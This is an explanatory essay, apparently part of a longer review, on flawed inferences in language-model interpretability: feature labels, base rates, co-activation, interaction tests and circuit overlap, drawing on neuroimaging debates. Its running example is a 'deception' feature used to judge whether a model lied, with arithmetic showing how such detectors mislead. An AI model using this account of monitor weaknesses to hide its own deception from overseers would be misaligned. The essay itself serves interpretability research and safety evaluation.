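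That is still 15 times the original rate. Someone who read only those 585 passages would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, so the feature is useful for deciding what to read, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model deceived anyone in a particular passage. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, make a similar distinction for brain imaging. They call it weak reverse inference when activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing, and strong reverse inference when researchers accept the hypothesis because it seems to be the best explanation of the activity.

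### Narrower settings

Hutzler (2014) defended reverse inference by restricting it to a known task, so that both probabilities in the ratio come from earlier studies of that task. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, a reply to the online version, Poldrack (2013) accepted the analysis but objected that researchers almost always use reverse inference in tasks where they do not know what to expect.

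For features, a narrower setting can change both the base rate of deception and the feature's selectivity. The table assumes throughout that the feature is active in 90% of deceptive passages.

| Setting | Share of passages that are deceptive | Feature active in honest passages | Chance of deception when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Customer service | 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
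| Bluffing game | 20% | 5% | 82% |
| Bluffing game with much talk of bluffing | 20% | 50% | 31% |

In customer service, the inference improves because spy novels and other fiction, which caused most of the false alarms in this example, rarely come up. In the bluffing game, it improves because lies are common. But players also talk about bluffing when they are being honest, and if the feature responds to this talk, most of the benefit disappears. A researcher therefore has to measure both rates again in the new setting, using passages known to be honest or deceptive. Telling a model to lie is an easy way to produce the deceptive passages, but these lies may activate different features from lies it tells unprompted.

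### Rival hypotheses

Machery (2014) proposed a defense of reverse inference that avoids base rates. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain, Machery treats activity in a brain area as evidence for one hypothesis over another and makes no claim about how probable either is. The comparison depends only on how often the area is active under each of the two hypotheses, so activity in many other circumstances doesn't weaken it.

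Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, and a researcher wants to know whether it lied or made a mistake. If the "deception" feature is active in 90% of lies and 30% of honest mistakes, its activity favors a lie by 3 to 1. The researcher doesn't need to know how often the feature is active in poetry or computer code.

This makes the comparison workable, but people who monitor a model usually want to know whether it lied. If mistakes are 50 times as common as lies, the odds still favor a mistake by 50 to 3 when the feature is active, so the chance of a lie is about 6%. The comparison also leaves out any hypothesis the researcher did not think of, a problem philosophers call choosing the "best of a bad lot". For example, the model might have been playing a dishonest character at the user's request. If the feature is active in 90% of those cases too, it cannot distinguish role-play from lying.

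### Decoding

Another response is to replace informal reading of the literature with decoding, in which a classifier predicts the mental process from a whole pattern of brain activity. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* states that standard analyses do not show that activity in an area is specific to one process, and describes a hope that decoding can provide a foundation for reverse inference. A classifier can combine many weakly selective areas, and testing it on new data shows how far to trust it.

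Poldrack helped develop NeuroSynth, a system released in 2011 that now includes results from more than 14,000 studies. It searches the text of papers for terms such as "working memory" and estimates how often each brain location is active in studies that use a term and in studies that don't. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. If they were right, activity there during social rejection would be good evidence that rejection involves pain.

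They based this on z-scores, and Yarkoni, in *Still not selective*, objected that z-scores do not measure support for a reverse inference. A high z-score is strong evidence that an area and a term are associated, but the association may be weak. Suppose an area is active in 12% of 5,000 studies of attention and 10% of 5,000 other studies. The z-score is 3.2, but the selectivity is only 1.2. If the area is also active in 20% of 30 studies of itching and 10% of 9,970 others, the z-score is 1.8 and the selectivity is 2. The estimate for itching is much less certain. Attention gets the higher z-score because people have studied it more, even though activity in the area is weaker evidence of attention than of itching.

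NeuroSynth also gives every term a prior probability of 50%, although Calzavarini and Cevolani report that pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%. A Bayes factor of 3 would raise a prior of 50% to 75%, but a prior of 3.5% only to about 10%. These frequencies also don't show how common pain is outside the scanner.

Interpretability researchers can train a classifier on a model's activations in the same way, and they run into the same problem with base rates. If 1% of passages are deceptive, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of deceptive passages and 95% of honest ones, only about 16% of the passages it labels deceptive will be deceptive.

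### Labels from the strongest examples

Feature labels are usually based only on the texts on which the feature is most active. This method does not measure selectivity, even though the resulting label looks like a statement of what the feature is selective for.

In the earlier example, 585 passages activated the "deception" feature, and 495 of them were honest. If the 20 passages that activated it most strongly are all deceptive, the label will seem perfect to someone who reads only those. These 20 show that very strong activity goes with deception. They don't show how often the feature is active in honest passages or inactive in deceptive ones, and a reverse inference depends on both.

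A higher threshold can make the label more accurate. Suppose the feature exceeds some high strength in 30 of the 100 deceptive passages and five of the honest ones. Then 86% of the passages above that threshold are deceptive, but the other 70 deceptive passages are missed. A researcher who bases a label on the strongest examples should therefore not apply it to every passage in which the feature's strength is above zero.

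Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they locate a concept in the brain by looking for the voxels that respond most strongly to it. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 260 visual concepts in *From Activation to Specificity*. For a concept such as "person surfing", they generated pictures of surfers, pictures of related things such as waves and beaches, and copies of the surfing pictures with the surfer edited out. A model trained on real brain scans then predicted each voxel's response. More than 70% of the regions with high activation failed to respond specifically to the concept. The test was demanding because it compared each voxel's response to the concept with its response to the related pictures and edits that activated it most. A region that failed could still respond more strongly to surfers than to most other things, but its response alone would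 not distinguish a surfer from a wave.

### "Reasoning" features and a few tokens

Researchers also look for features of a process, such as reasoning, by comparing text that involves it with text that does not. Written reasoning uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" especially often, so this comparison may find features for those words instead of features for reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step solutions and explanations from general web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, or a short phrase, into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

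That range includes small effects, because a feature counted if its average activity rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, the rise was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 23% to 66% of features.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to help examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated it, passages without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that should not. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks". The researchers classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

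This shows that none of these features is active exactly when the model reads or writes reasoning. They may still be useful as evidence. Even a feature with a selectivity of 18 has exceptions, and a program that searches for them will probably find some. Calculating how much evidence a feature provides requires knowing how common the exceptions are in ordinary use. The token experiment is more informative about what the features respond to, because it activates them with text that contains no reasoning.

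Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason SAEs might favor such features. Suppose reasoning text always produces a cue of strength a along one direction, plus a component of typical length b that varies from text to text and is spread evenly over many other directions. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty of λ times the total strength of their features. If the dictionary has one feature for each of these directions, the best code reduces every strength by λ/2 and removes any feature weaker than λ/2.

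With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 other directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other component starts at the same length, but its strength along each direction is typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that on average at most 1.4% of its squared length survives. The SAE would therefore keep the cue and lose nearly everything that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another. They present this only as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how real SAEs are trained. They also note that many features together might represent reasoning even if no single one does.

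### When a label does not describe the effect

A feature's label can correctly describe when the feature is active but be wrong about what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by steering, or adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text.

One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature caused disclaimers, strengthening it should not make them rarer. But it did. The model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its normal answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?". The rate fell to 34.4% when the feature was strengthened, and to zero at twice that strength. Instead, the model wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". However,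 most of this text was damaged. At the lower strength, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of the 96 normal answers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a feature in Gemma-2-2B the clearer case. Its label also mentions self-disclaimers. When they subtracted its direction, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, and answers written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was nearly as varied as before. But the drop in disclaimers is what would be expected from the label, and only the rise in "we" is not. The "we" also did not simply replace the disclaimers, since every answer used it, including the 61.1% that still had a disclaimer.

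No one knows how often labels fail in this way. A screen of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no further case of one coherent style changing into another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the strengths where a change of style would appear.

Their experiment with several features at once shows more clearly how much a label can omit. They suppressed the disclaimer feature together with two others, labeled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Some recipes for tomato soup then kept their layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content, though nothing in the three labels suggests a connection to soup. Such codes appeared in seven of 72 answers on all topics, compared with six of 2,400 when the researchers added random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount, and none of 360 when they suppressed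 other sets of three features.

### A label that passed a causal test

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives much better support for its reverse inference that Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding when it predicted the year in an academic citation. Few people would expect a model to do arithmetic there, so the active feature's label alone would be weak evidence that it did.

But Lindsey and colleagues also found that the numbers being added ended in the digits named in the label, and that replacing the feature changed the year's final digit to the one addition requires. If the replacement had just disrupted the model, and every final digit had been equally likely, the year would have ended in the correct digit one time in ten. On that assumption, the intervention alone gives a Bayes factor of about 10.

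A "deception" label is harder to test because it doesn't imply such an exact result. Researchers could still predict that ablating the feature would lead the model to give the answer it would otherwise have concealed, without changing its honest answers or its ability to summarize a spy novel. If the ablation only made its answers different or worse, that would be little evidence that the feature was involved in deception.

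### From overlap to a shared process

Reverse inference is more tempting when two tasks activate the same feature. The argument is then "task B activates the feature for process A, so B involves A", as in the dispute over social rejection and pain. This inference requires a valid test against the conjunction null, to establish that the unit responds in both tasks. It also requires selectivity, because a unit that responds to pain and rejection may respond equally to surprise.

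A better conjunction test cannot make up for poor selectivity, and looking for overlap tends to pick out the least selective features. Suppose that 500 features in a dictionary have labels related to arithmetic. Of these, 450 are selective, each active in only 2% of tasks that involve no arithmetic. The other 50 respond to anything with numbers in it, and each is active in 60% of those tasks. On average, a task without arithmetic will activate nine of the selective features and 30 of the broad ones. A researcher who compares it with a real arithmetic task will find 39 "arithmetic" features that really are active in both. About 77% of them will be broad features, which make up only 10% of the features with arithmetic labels.

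Control prompts that closely resemble B but do not involve A would show which features are broad. If A is subtraction and B is working out the length of a journey from a bus timetable, the control could ask which buses in the same timetable stop at the station. Features that are just as active on the control provide no evidence that the model subtracts to find the journey's length.

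## Features that are active together on the same input

Besides checking whether one feature is active in two tasks, researchers look at which features co-activate, meaning that they are active on the same input. They often conclude that these features work together. When a model answers a question about the capital of China, a feature for China and a feature for capital cities may both be active, and the model may well combine them to produce "Beijing". But both features could also be active on a travel article that mentions China and several capital cities, where there is no need to combine them.

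### Why features co-activate

Two features may be active on the same input just because the properties they represent occur together. British newspapers contain both British spellings and prices in pounds, so features for these will often be active in the same article, even if no later component of the model uses both.

An earlier component may also activate both features. For instance, an early feature for recipes could activate one later feature for quantities and another for instructions. Ablating either later feature would have no effect on the other. Neuroscientists call this problem common input. According to *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis*, they can remove its effect statistically if they have recorded the source, but an unrecorded source can always remain. Interpretability researchers can record every component of a model,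 so their only difficulty is finding the source.

Two co-active features may also jointly represent one concept. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features in large dictionaries are often combinations of features from smaller ones. For example, a large dictionary might have a single feature for Paris, while a small one has separate features for France and capital cities that both activate whenever a text mentions Paris. This is the reverse of feature splitting, and the co-activation depends on the choice of dictionary.

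Features from different layers can be near-duplicates. For example, SAEs trained on the residual stream after layers 8 and 9 may each learn a feature for the same direction. These two features will nearly always be active together because they detect the same signal.

### Functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity, which is a statistical dependence between the activity of two neural systems, from effective connectivity, which is the influence that one system exerts on the other (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013, *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*). Different patterns of influence can produce the same correlations.

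Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, explain how little a correlation between two brain regions establishes. The regions may influence each other in an unknown direction, either directly or through other regions, or they may both interact with a third region. Even this conclusion requires ruling out artifacts such as head movement. But correlations do narrow the possibilities. Suppose region A correlates with B and with C, but B and C don't correlate with each other. The most likely explanation is that B and C both influence A, because if A influenced both, B and C would probably correlate.

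Neuroscientists often estimate effective connectivity by comparing models of which brain regions influence which. Friston, Moran and Seth describe one such comparison for loss of consciousness under anesthesia. A model that included an unrecorded source in the thalamus explained recordings from the cortex better than models without one.

Correlation is enough for some purposes. *FNF* (2026) uses a standard fMRI method to find groups of neurons in language models that consistently activate together, and uses these groups to judge whether two models belong to the same family. This requires a recognizable pattern of activity, but no knowledge of how the neurons affect each other.

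### The interaction test

Two features can work together without influencing each other, if the effect of one on the output depends on whether the other is present. To test for this, a researcher measures an output Y in four conditions: with both features on (Y₁₁), with only the first on (Y₁₀), with only the second on (Y₀₁) and with neither on (Y₀₀). The interaction is

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

This equals (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀), the effect of the first feature when the second is on minus its effect when the second is off. Friston and Price (2011) call an interaction "a difference in a difference" in *Modules and brain mapping*. The table gives three invented cases in which Y is the logit of the correct answer.

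| Case | Both on | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Redundant | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

In the additive case, the first feature adds 2.0 to the logit and the second adds 1.5, whether or not the other is on, so they do not interact. In the reinforcing case, each adds 0.5 by itself but 3.0 when the other is on. This could happen if each feature directly adds 0.5, and a later neuron that is active only when both are on adds another 2.5.

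In both cases, the features are active together and ablating them together lowers the logit by 3.5. Two tasks could therefore activate the same pair of features and depend on the pair equally, even though the model combines the features in only one task.

In the redundant case, ablating either feature alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Friston and Price describe a similar case in patients with brain damage. Damage to the left putamen, left insula or left parietal cortex alone did not impair reading, but damage to all three did. They infer that reading can use either of two pathways.

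The four conditions are harder to create when the second feature is in a later layer and depends on the first. Ablating the first then switches off the second too, so the researcher has to hold the second at its usual strength to measure Y₀₁. Without this step, Y₀₁ in the additive case would be 0.5 instead of 2.0, and the features would appear to have an interaction of 1.5.

### Logits and probabilities

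Whether two features interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the numbers in the table are the correct answer's lead over the other in logits. A lead of y corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). In the additive case, the four probabilities are 98.2%, 92.4%, 88.1% and 62.2%, which give an interaction of −20 percentage points. The features seem to interfere with each other because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If all four leads were 6 lower, the interaction would still be 0 in logits but about +8 percentage points in probabilities.

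Logits are usually the better scale for studying how a model combines features, because they are closer to the sums in the residual stream. Probabilities show how much an interaction affects the model's answers.

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, discusses the same problem in psychology experiments. A measure that rises with the underlying quantity, but not in proportion to it, can show an interaction that is absent from the quantity itself. A crossover, in which the first feature raises Y when the second is on and lowers Y when the second is off, is stronger evidence of an interaction because such a measure cannot create one.

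Henson also warns that additive effects do not have to come from separate processes, since a single process could respond to the sum of two influences. Likewise, two features with zero interaction may still affect the output through the same later component.

### Pure insertion

Cognitive subtraction assumes pure insertion, which rules out interactions between processes. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston and colleagues (1996) argued that this assumption does not hold in the brain. They recommended factorial designs, which measure processes in combination, as the interaction test does.

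Their example was naming objects, which requires recognizing an object and retrieving its name. Recognizing objects activated the inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, but the size of this effect depended strongly on whether people also retrieved the name. Retrieving names alone did not activate the area.

Suppose the signal in a brain region is 12 when people only recognize objects, 10 when they only retrieve names, 16 when they do both and 10 when they do neither. Subtracting recognition alone from the full task leaves 4, which a subtraction study would attribute to retrieval. But retrieval alone adds nothing, so the whole difference comes from the interaction between recognition and retrieval. Friston and Price later described the idea that the extra activation belongs to the added process as their "first misconception".

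An SAE can violate a similar assumption if adding one property to a text changes which features represent another property. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 70 known features. For each pair tested, it compared the SAE features active when both known features were present with the union of those active when each was present alone. The two sets were consistent if the SAE was wide enough.

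### How additive are SAE features?

An SAE's decoder adds its features together, but the rest of the model may not respond additively. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this on six tasks in each of three models. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features, removed various subsets and measured the output. They then fitted one formula that added up the features' individual effects and another that also included a term for each pair of features.

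For subsets left out of the fitting, the order predicted by the additive formula had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual order. Including pairs raised the average to 0.996, and the correlation improved in all 18 combinations of model and task. So co-active features mostly contributed separately in these tests, though some interacted.

The result may partly reflect the choice of layer. Ma, Mei and Sala ran the main tests about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model, which leaves little later computation in which features could interact. The additive formula usually did worse in earlier layers. It also did much worse when they added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B instead of removing features that were already active. In that test, adding up the individual effects left 64% of the variation in the model's response to a set of difficult questions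 unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%.

Features that often co-activate are not necessarily the ones that interact. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) note that an ordinary SAE decoder adds the directions for "star" and "coffee" in the same way whether a text is about Starbucks or about an astronomer drinking coffee. Their decoder also has terms for the product of two or three features' strengths. The strength of the interactions it learned correlated at only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlated at 0.82. These interactions help reconstruct the model's activations, which does not guarantee that they affect its output, but steering along some of them did move the output towards the combined meaning.

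### Testing groups of co-active features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025, published 2026) used co-activation to find groups of features and then intervened on the groups. They gave Gemma-2-2B questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". The questions covered three facts about each of 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations (such as the past tense) of eight verbs.

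For each prompt, one study kept the five strongest features at each token in each layer. It linked two features in adjacent layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Features connected by these links formed a group.

Correlated activation is weak evidence that the features in a group work together. The prompts about capitals had only about 30 tokens. If two features are active on the token "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever each one does. Many links may also join near-duplicate features in adjacent layers.

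Deng and colleagues relied on interventions to find out what the groups do because the labels were little help; no label in the groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. When they ablated the China group in the prompt about China's capital, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97% to below 5%, and the most likely answers were other capitals, with Madrid highest at 39%. When they instead ablated the group for capitals, the most likely next words included "China".

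They then ablated the group for the concept or relation in the question and amplified the group for a different concept or relation. For example, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should make the model give Nigeria's capital when asked for China's. Replacing both the country and relation groups should make it answer a different question, such as what language people speak in Nigeria. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

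| Groups changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These rates are somewhat inflated because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strengths that worked best on the same tests. Even so, the results for countries are good evidence that the groups affect the answer in the expected way, and that a researcher can change the concept and the relation separately or together. The evidence is much weaker for verbs, because the model almost never gave the intended synonym, antonym or past tense after the researchers changed the relation.

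The interventions do not show that co-activation is a good way to choose groups. For country facts, using only the most influential feature for each concept or relation achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. The full groups did 10 to 15 percentage points better, but several features might outperform one however they were chosen. A fairer comparison would use groups of the same size and strength, active on the same tokens, but chosen without regard to correlation. The finding that most country groups begin in the first layer, while relation groups are concentrated in later layers, also depends on the grouping rule.

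Nor does success in changing both groups show that they interact, since two additive effects could produce it. The results for one prompt come close to an interaction test. When the question was about China's capital, the probability of "English", Nigeria's main language, was as follows:

- below 0.11% with neither group amplified
- below 0.57% with only the Nigeria group amplified
- 20% with only the language group amplified
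- 75% with both amplified

Measured in probabilities, the interaction is about 55 percentage points. On a logit scale, even its sign is uncertain. The interaction would be about +0.9 if the first two probabilities were 0.1% and 0.5%, but about −1.4 if they were 0.01% and 0.5%. The conditions also differed slightly in amplification strength, and the measurement with neither group amplified used a differently worded prompt. Settling the question would require the exact probabilities for all four conditions, measured with the same prompt and strengths.

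## Overlap between circuits and cross-task faithfulness

A feature can be active in two tasks, or alongside another feature, without affecting the model's answer. Circuit discovery instead selects parts of a model by their effect on the output. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that largely reproduces its behavior on a task. Researchers who have a circuit for each of two tasks can count the parts the circuits share or test whether one task's circuit is enough for the other task, but these two comparisons often give different results.

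### How researchers find a circuit

The components are usually attention heads and MLPs. They pass information through the residual stream, so each one connects to every later component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters.

Researchers find the connections that matter for a task by pairing each clean prompt with a corrupted prompt of the same form that calls for a different answer. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". A metric, m, measures how strongly the model favors the clean prompt's answer, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Computation that is the same for both prompts cancels out, and the remaining connections carry the difference between the prompts to the answer.

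The direct way to score a connection is to patch its value from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure the change in m. This requires a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs. For a connection from component i to component j, it multiplies the difference in i's output between the two prompts by the gradient of m with respect to j's input.

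The gradient is misleading where an effect has leveled off. Suppose a connection has a value of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and m rises in step with this value until both reach 1, then stays flat. Patching the connection would lower m by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. If the connection's values on five blends are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the two lowest values and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

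The researcher then ranks the connections by the absolute value of their scores. They can keep a fixed share, such as the top 2.5%, or add connections in order until the circuit reproduces a given share of the model's behavior, often 85%.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another measure of how importance passes between layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. A Jaccard similarity between circuits therefore means little unless the same method produced both.

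### Testing one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness measures how much of the behavior on task A survives when only the circuit for task B is intact. The researcher first runs the model on a corrupted prompt from task A and stores the value of every connection. The model then runs on the matching clean prompt. Connections in circuit B work normally, and all others receive their stored values. The score is

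F(A, B) = average of [m(A with circuit B) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

where the average is over all pairs of prompts. A score of 1 means that the model favors the clean answer as strongly as it does when the whole model is intact. A score of 0 means that it behaves as if it had received the corrupted prompt.

Both prompts come from task A. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) emphasize in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that only the choice of connections comes from task B, and no activation from B enters the calculation. If B is addition and A is subject–verb agreement, the test shows whether the connections that matter for addition can also carry what the model needs to choose a verb. It does not show whether they carry the same information in both tasks.

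Suppose m is 4 on a clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If m is 2 with circuit B, the score is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A model that favours neither answer has m = 0 and a score of 0.5, so a score of 0.4 would mean the model still favours the wrong answer. Scores can exceed 1, because a circuit may omit connections that work against the right answer.

A task's own circuit rarely scores 1, so researchers often divide F(A, B) by F(A, A). This makes different tasks easier to compare but can inflate weak results. If A's own circuit scores only 0.5, circuit B's score of 0.4 becomes 0.8.

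### Why overlap cannot show the direction of transfer

Hanna and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 small that transferred much better in one direction than the other. In the Capital-Country task, the model completes prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". In the Hypernymy task, it names a category, as in "diamonds, and other", where "gems" is correct. The circuits' components had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on Hypernymy.

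They also compared two variants of Greater-Than, a task where the model has to continue with a larger number than the one before. One variant used price ranges and the other sequences of years. The overlap between their circuits was 0.64, only slightly higher than for the other pair, yet both circuits transferred well.

Jaccard similarity is the same whichever circuit comes first, so each pair of circuits has one similarity score but two faithfulness scores, one for each direction of transfer. Suppose one circuit has 100 components and another consists of 58 of these. Their similarity is 0.58, and the smaller circuit lacks 42 of the larger one's components. Two circuits of 79 components that share 58 also have a similarity of 0.58, but each lacks 21 of the other's components. We would expect one-way transfer in the first example and similar transfer in both directions in the second. Hanna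 and colleagues think the Hypernymy circuit transferred better because it was much larger than the others.

A directed measure, such as the share of circuit A that circuit B contains, would distinguish these examples, but it would still weight every part equally. The connection from the input to the first MLP is often crucial, so a circuit could contain nearly all of another and still fail on the other's task because it lacks that connection.

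Hanna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between component overlap and cross-task faithfulness across all their pairs of tasks. But they warn that overlap predicts little when it is moderate, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

A larger comparison by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, supports this warning. They examined 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences about two people and sentences about three. They counted a circuit as transferring if it performed about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did.

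| Result | Pairs | Median overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The median overlap is almost the same whether transfer works in both directions or only one.

### Sums, spelling and parsing

Some people whose brain damage has severely impaired their grammar can still do arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues examined whether language models similarly separate the two abilities. They used five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks, each with 500 prompt pairs. The tasks included sums, rewriting expressions without calculating them, parsing, and language tasks such as subject–verb agreement. They compared circuits of three sizes: the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task.

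The table gives the scores of five of the 2.5% circuits in Qwen3-8B, before any division by the score of a task's own circuit.

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
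| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The two sets of sums differed only in format. One used digits ("2 * 1 + 3" and "5") and the other used words ("two times one plus three" and "five"). Each circuit worked about as well on the other format as that format's own circuit did. This was also true of Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Qwen models, where the transferred circuit scored at least 87% as high as the format's own. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose words circuit scored 0.26 on digits, compared with 0.41 for its digits circuit. But Gemma solved only 41% of the sums in words, so there may not have been much of a mechanism for solving them to find.

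The digits and words circuits are nearly interchangeable. This is good evidence that they do not depend on particular number tokens, because the formats differ in both their inputs and their answers. However, each circuit scores only about 0.6 on its own task, so both leave out much of what the model uses to calculate. If the clean and corrupted baselines are roughly symmetric, a circuit with this score barely favors the right answer.

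In the spelling-out task, the model rewrites "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three" without working out the answer. The digits circuit scored only 0.40 on this task, compared with 0.98 for the task's own circuit, even though the expressions were the same as in the sums. This suggests that the circuit depends on what the model has to do with an expression and not just on the expression itself. The spelling circuit transferred better to sums in digits, scoring 0.48 where the digits circuit itself scored only 0.60.

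Kisako and colleagues suspect that the 2.5% spelling circuit contained spare connections, because it scored reasonably well on sums and because of the results under the 0.85 rule. Under that rule, a smaller circuit is enough for spelling, while the circuits for sums presumably have to grow. Cross-task scores in Qwen3-8B then fell, especially for the circuits for spelling and its reverse, and arithmetic separated more clearly from language. Some of the apparent transfer from spelling to sums therefore depended on connections that spelling didn't need. But a smaller circuit tends to score lower on any other task, so the fall does not show that the removed connections were specific to arithmetic.

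The main tests also scored only the first token of each answer. To start spelling out "2 * 12 + 3", a model only has to convert the first number to "two", so the spelling circuit may include little of what the model needs for the rest of the expression. In a follow-up test on Qwen3-8B, Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers with the same circuits and found a broadly similar pattern for spelling, but they did not search for new circuits based on whole answers.

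Both parsing tasks require the model to find which items group together, and they were meant to give language and arithmetic the best chance of sharing a circuit. For expressions, the model had to identify the part to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". For sentences, it had to identify the main word of the smallest phrase, which is "students" in "many students study" but "study" in "students often study". But neither circuit scored above 0.26 on the other task in any of the five models.

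Low scores like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for subject–verb agreement scored 0.31 on parsing expressions, higher than the sentence-parsing circuit's 0.18, although choosing between "is" and "are" has little to do with the order of operations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agreement circuit scored 0.40 and the expression-parsing circuit scored 0.51. Dividing the first score by the second would suggest that the agreement circuit achieves 78% of the possible transfer. When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B instead of only the first token, the agreement circuit's score on parsing expressions fell, so first-token scoring explains at least part of its apparent transfer.

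Kisako and colleagues found no clear evidence that language and arithmetic share a circuit. The expression-parsing circuit also did poorly on ordinary sums, scoring 0.24 on digits. The researchers suggest that the models may solve sums with heuristics instead of parsing them step by step. If so, failed transfer between the parsing tasks is weak evidence about how the models usually do arithmetic. Language and arithmetic could also share a grouping step that the test missed. The tasks need different inputs and answers, so transfer can fail because a connection is missing at either end.

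### Parts that every task needs

A circuit has to run from the input tokens to the logits. Comparing clean and corrupted prompts cancels out much of what a model does with any text, but the model still has to read the tokens that differ and write the answer that differs. Two tasks may therefore share connections for reading and writing even if the steps in between have nothing in common.

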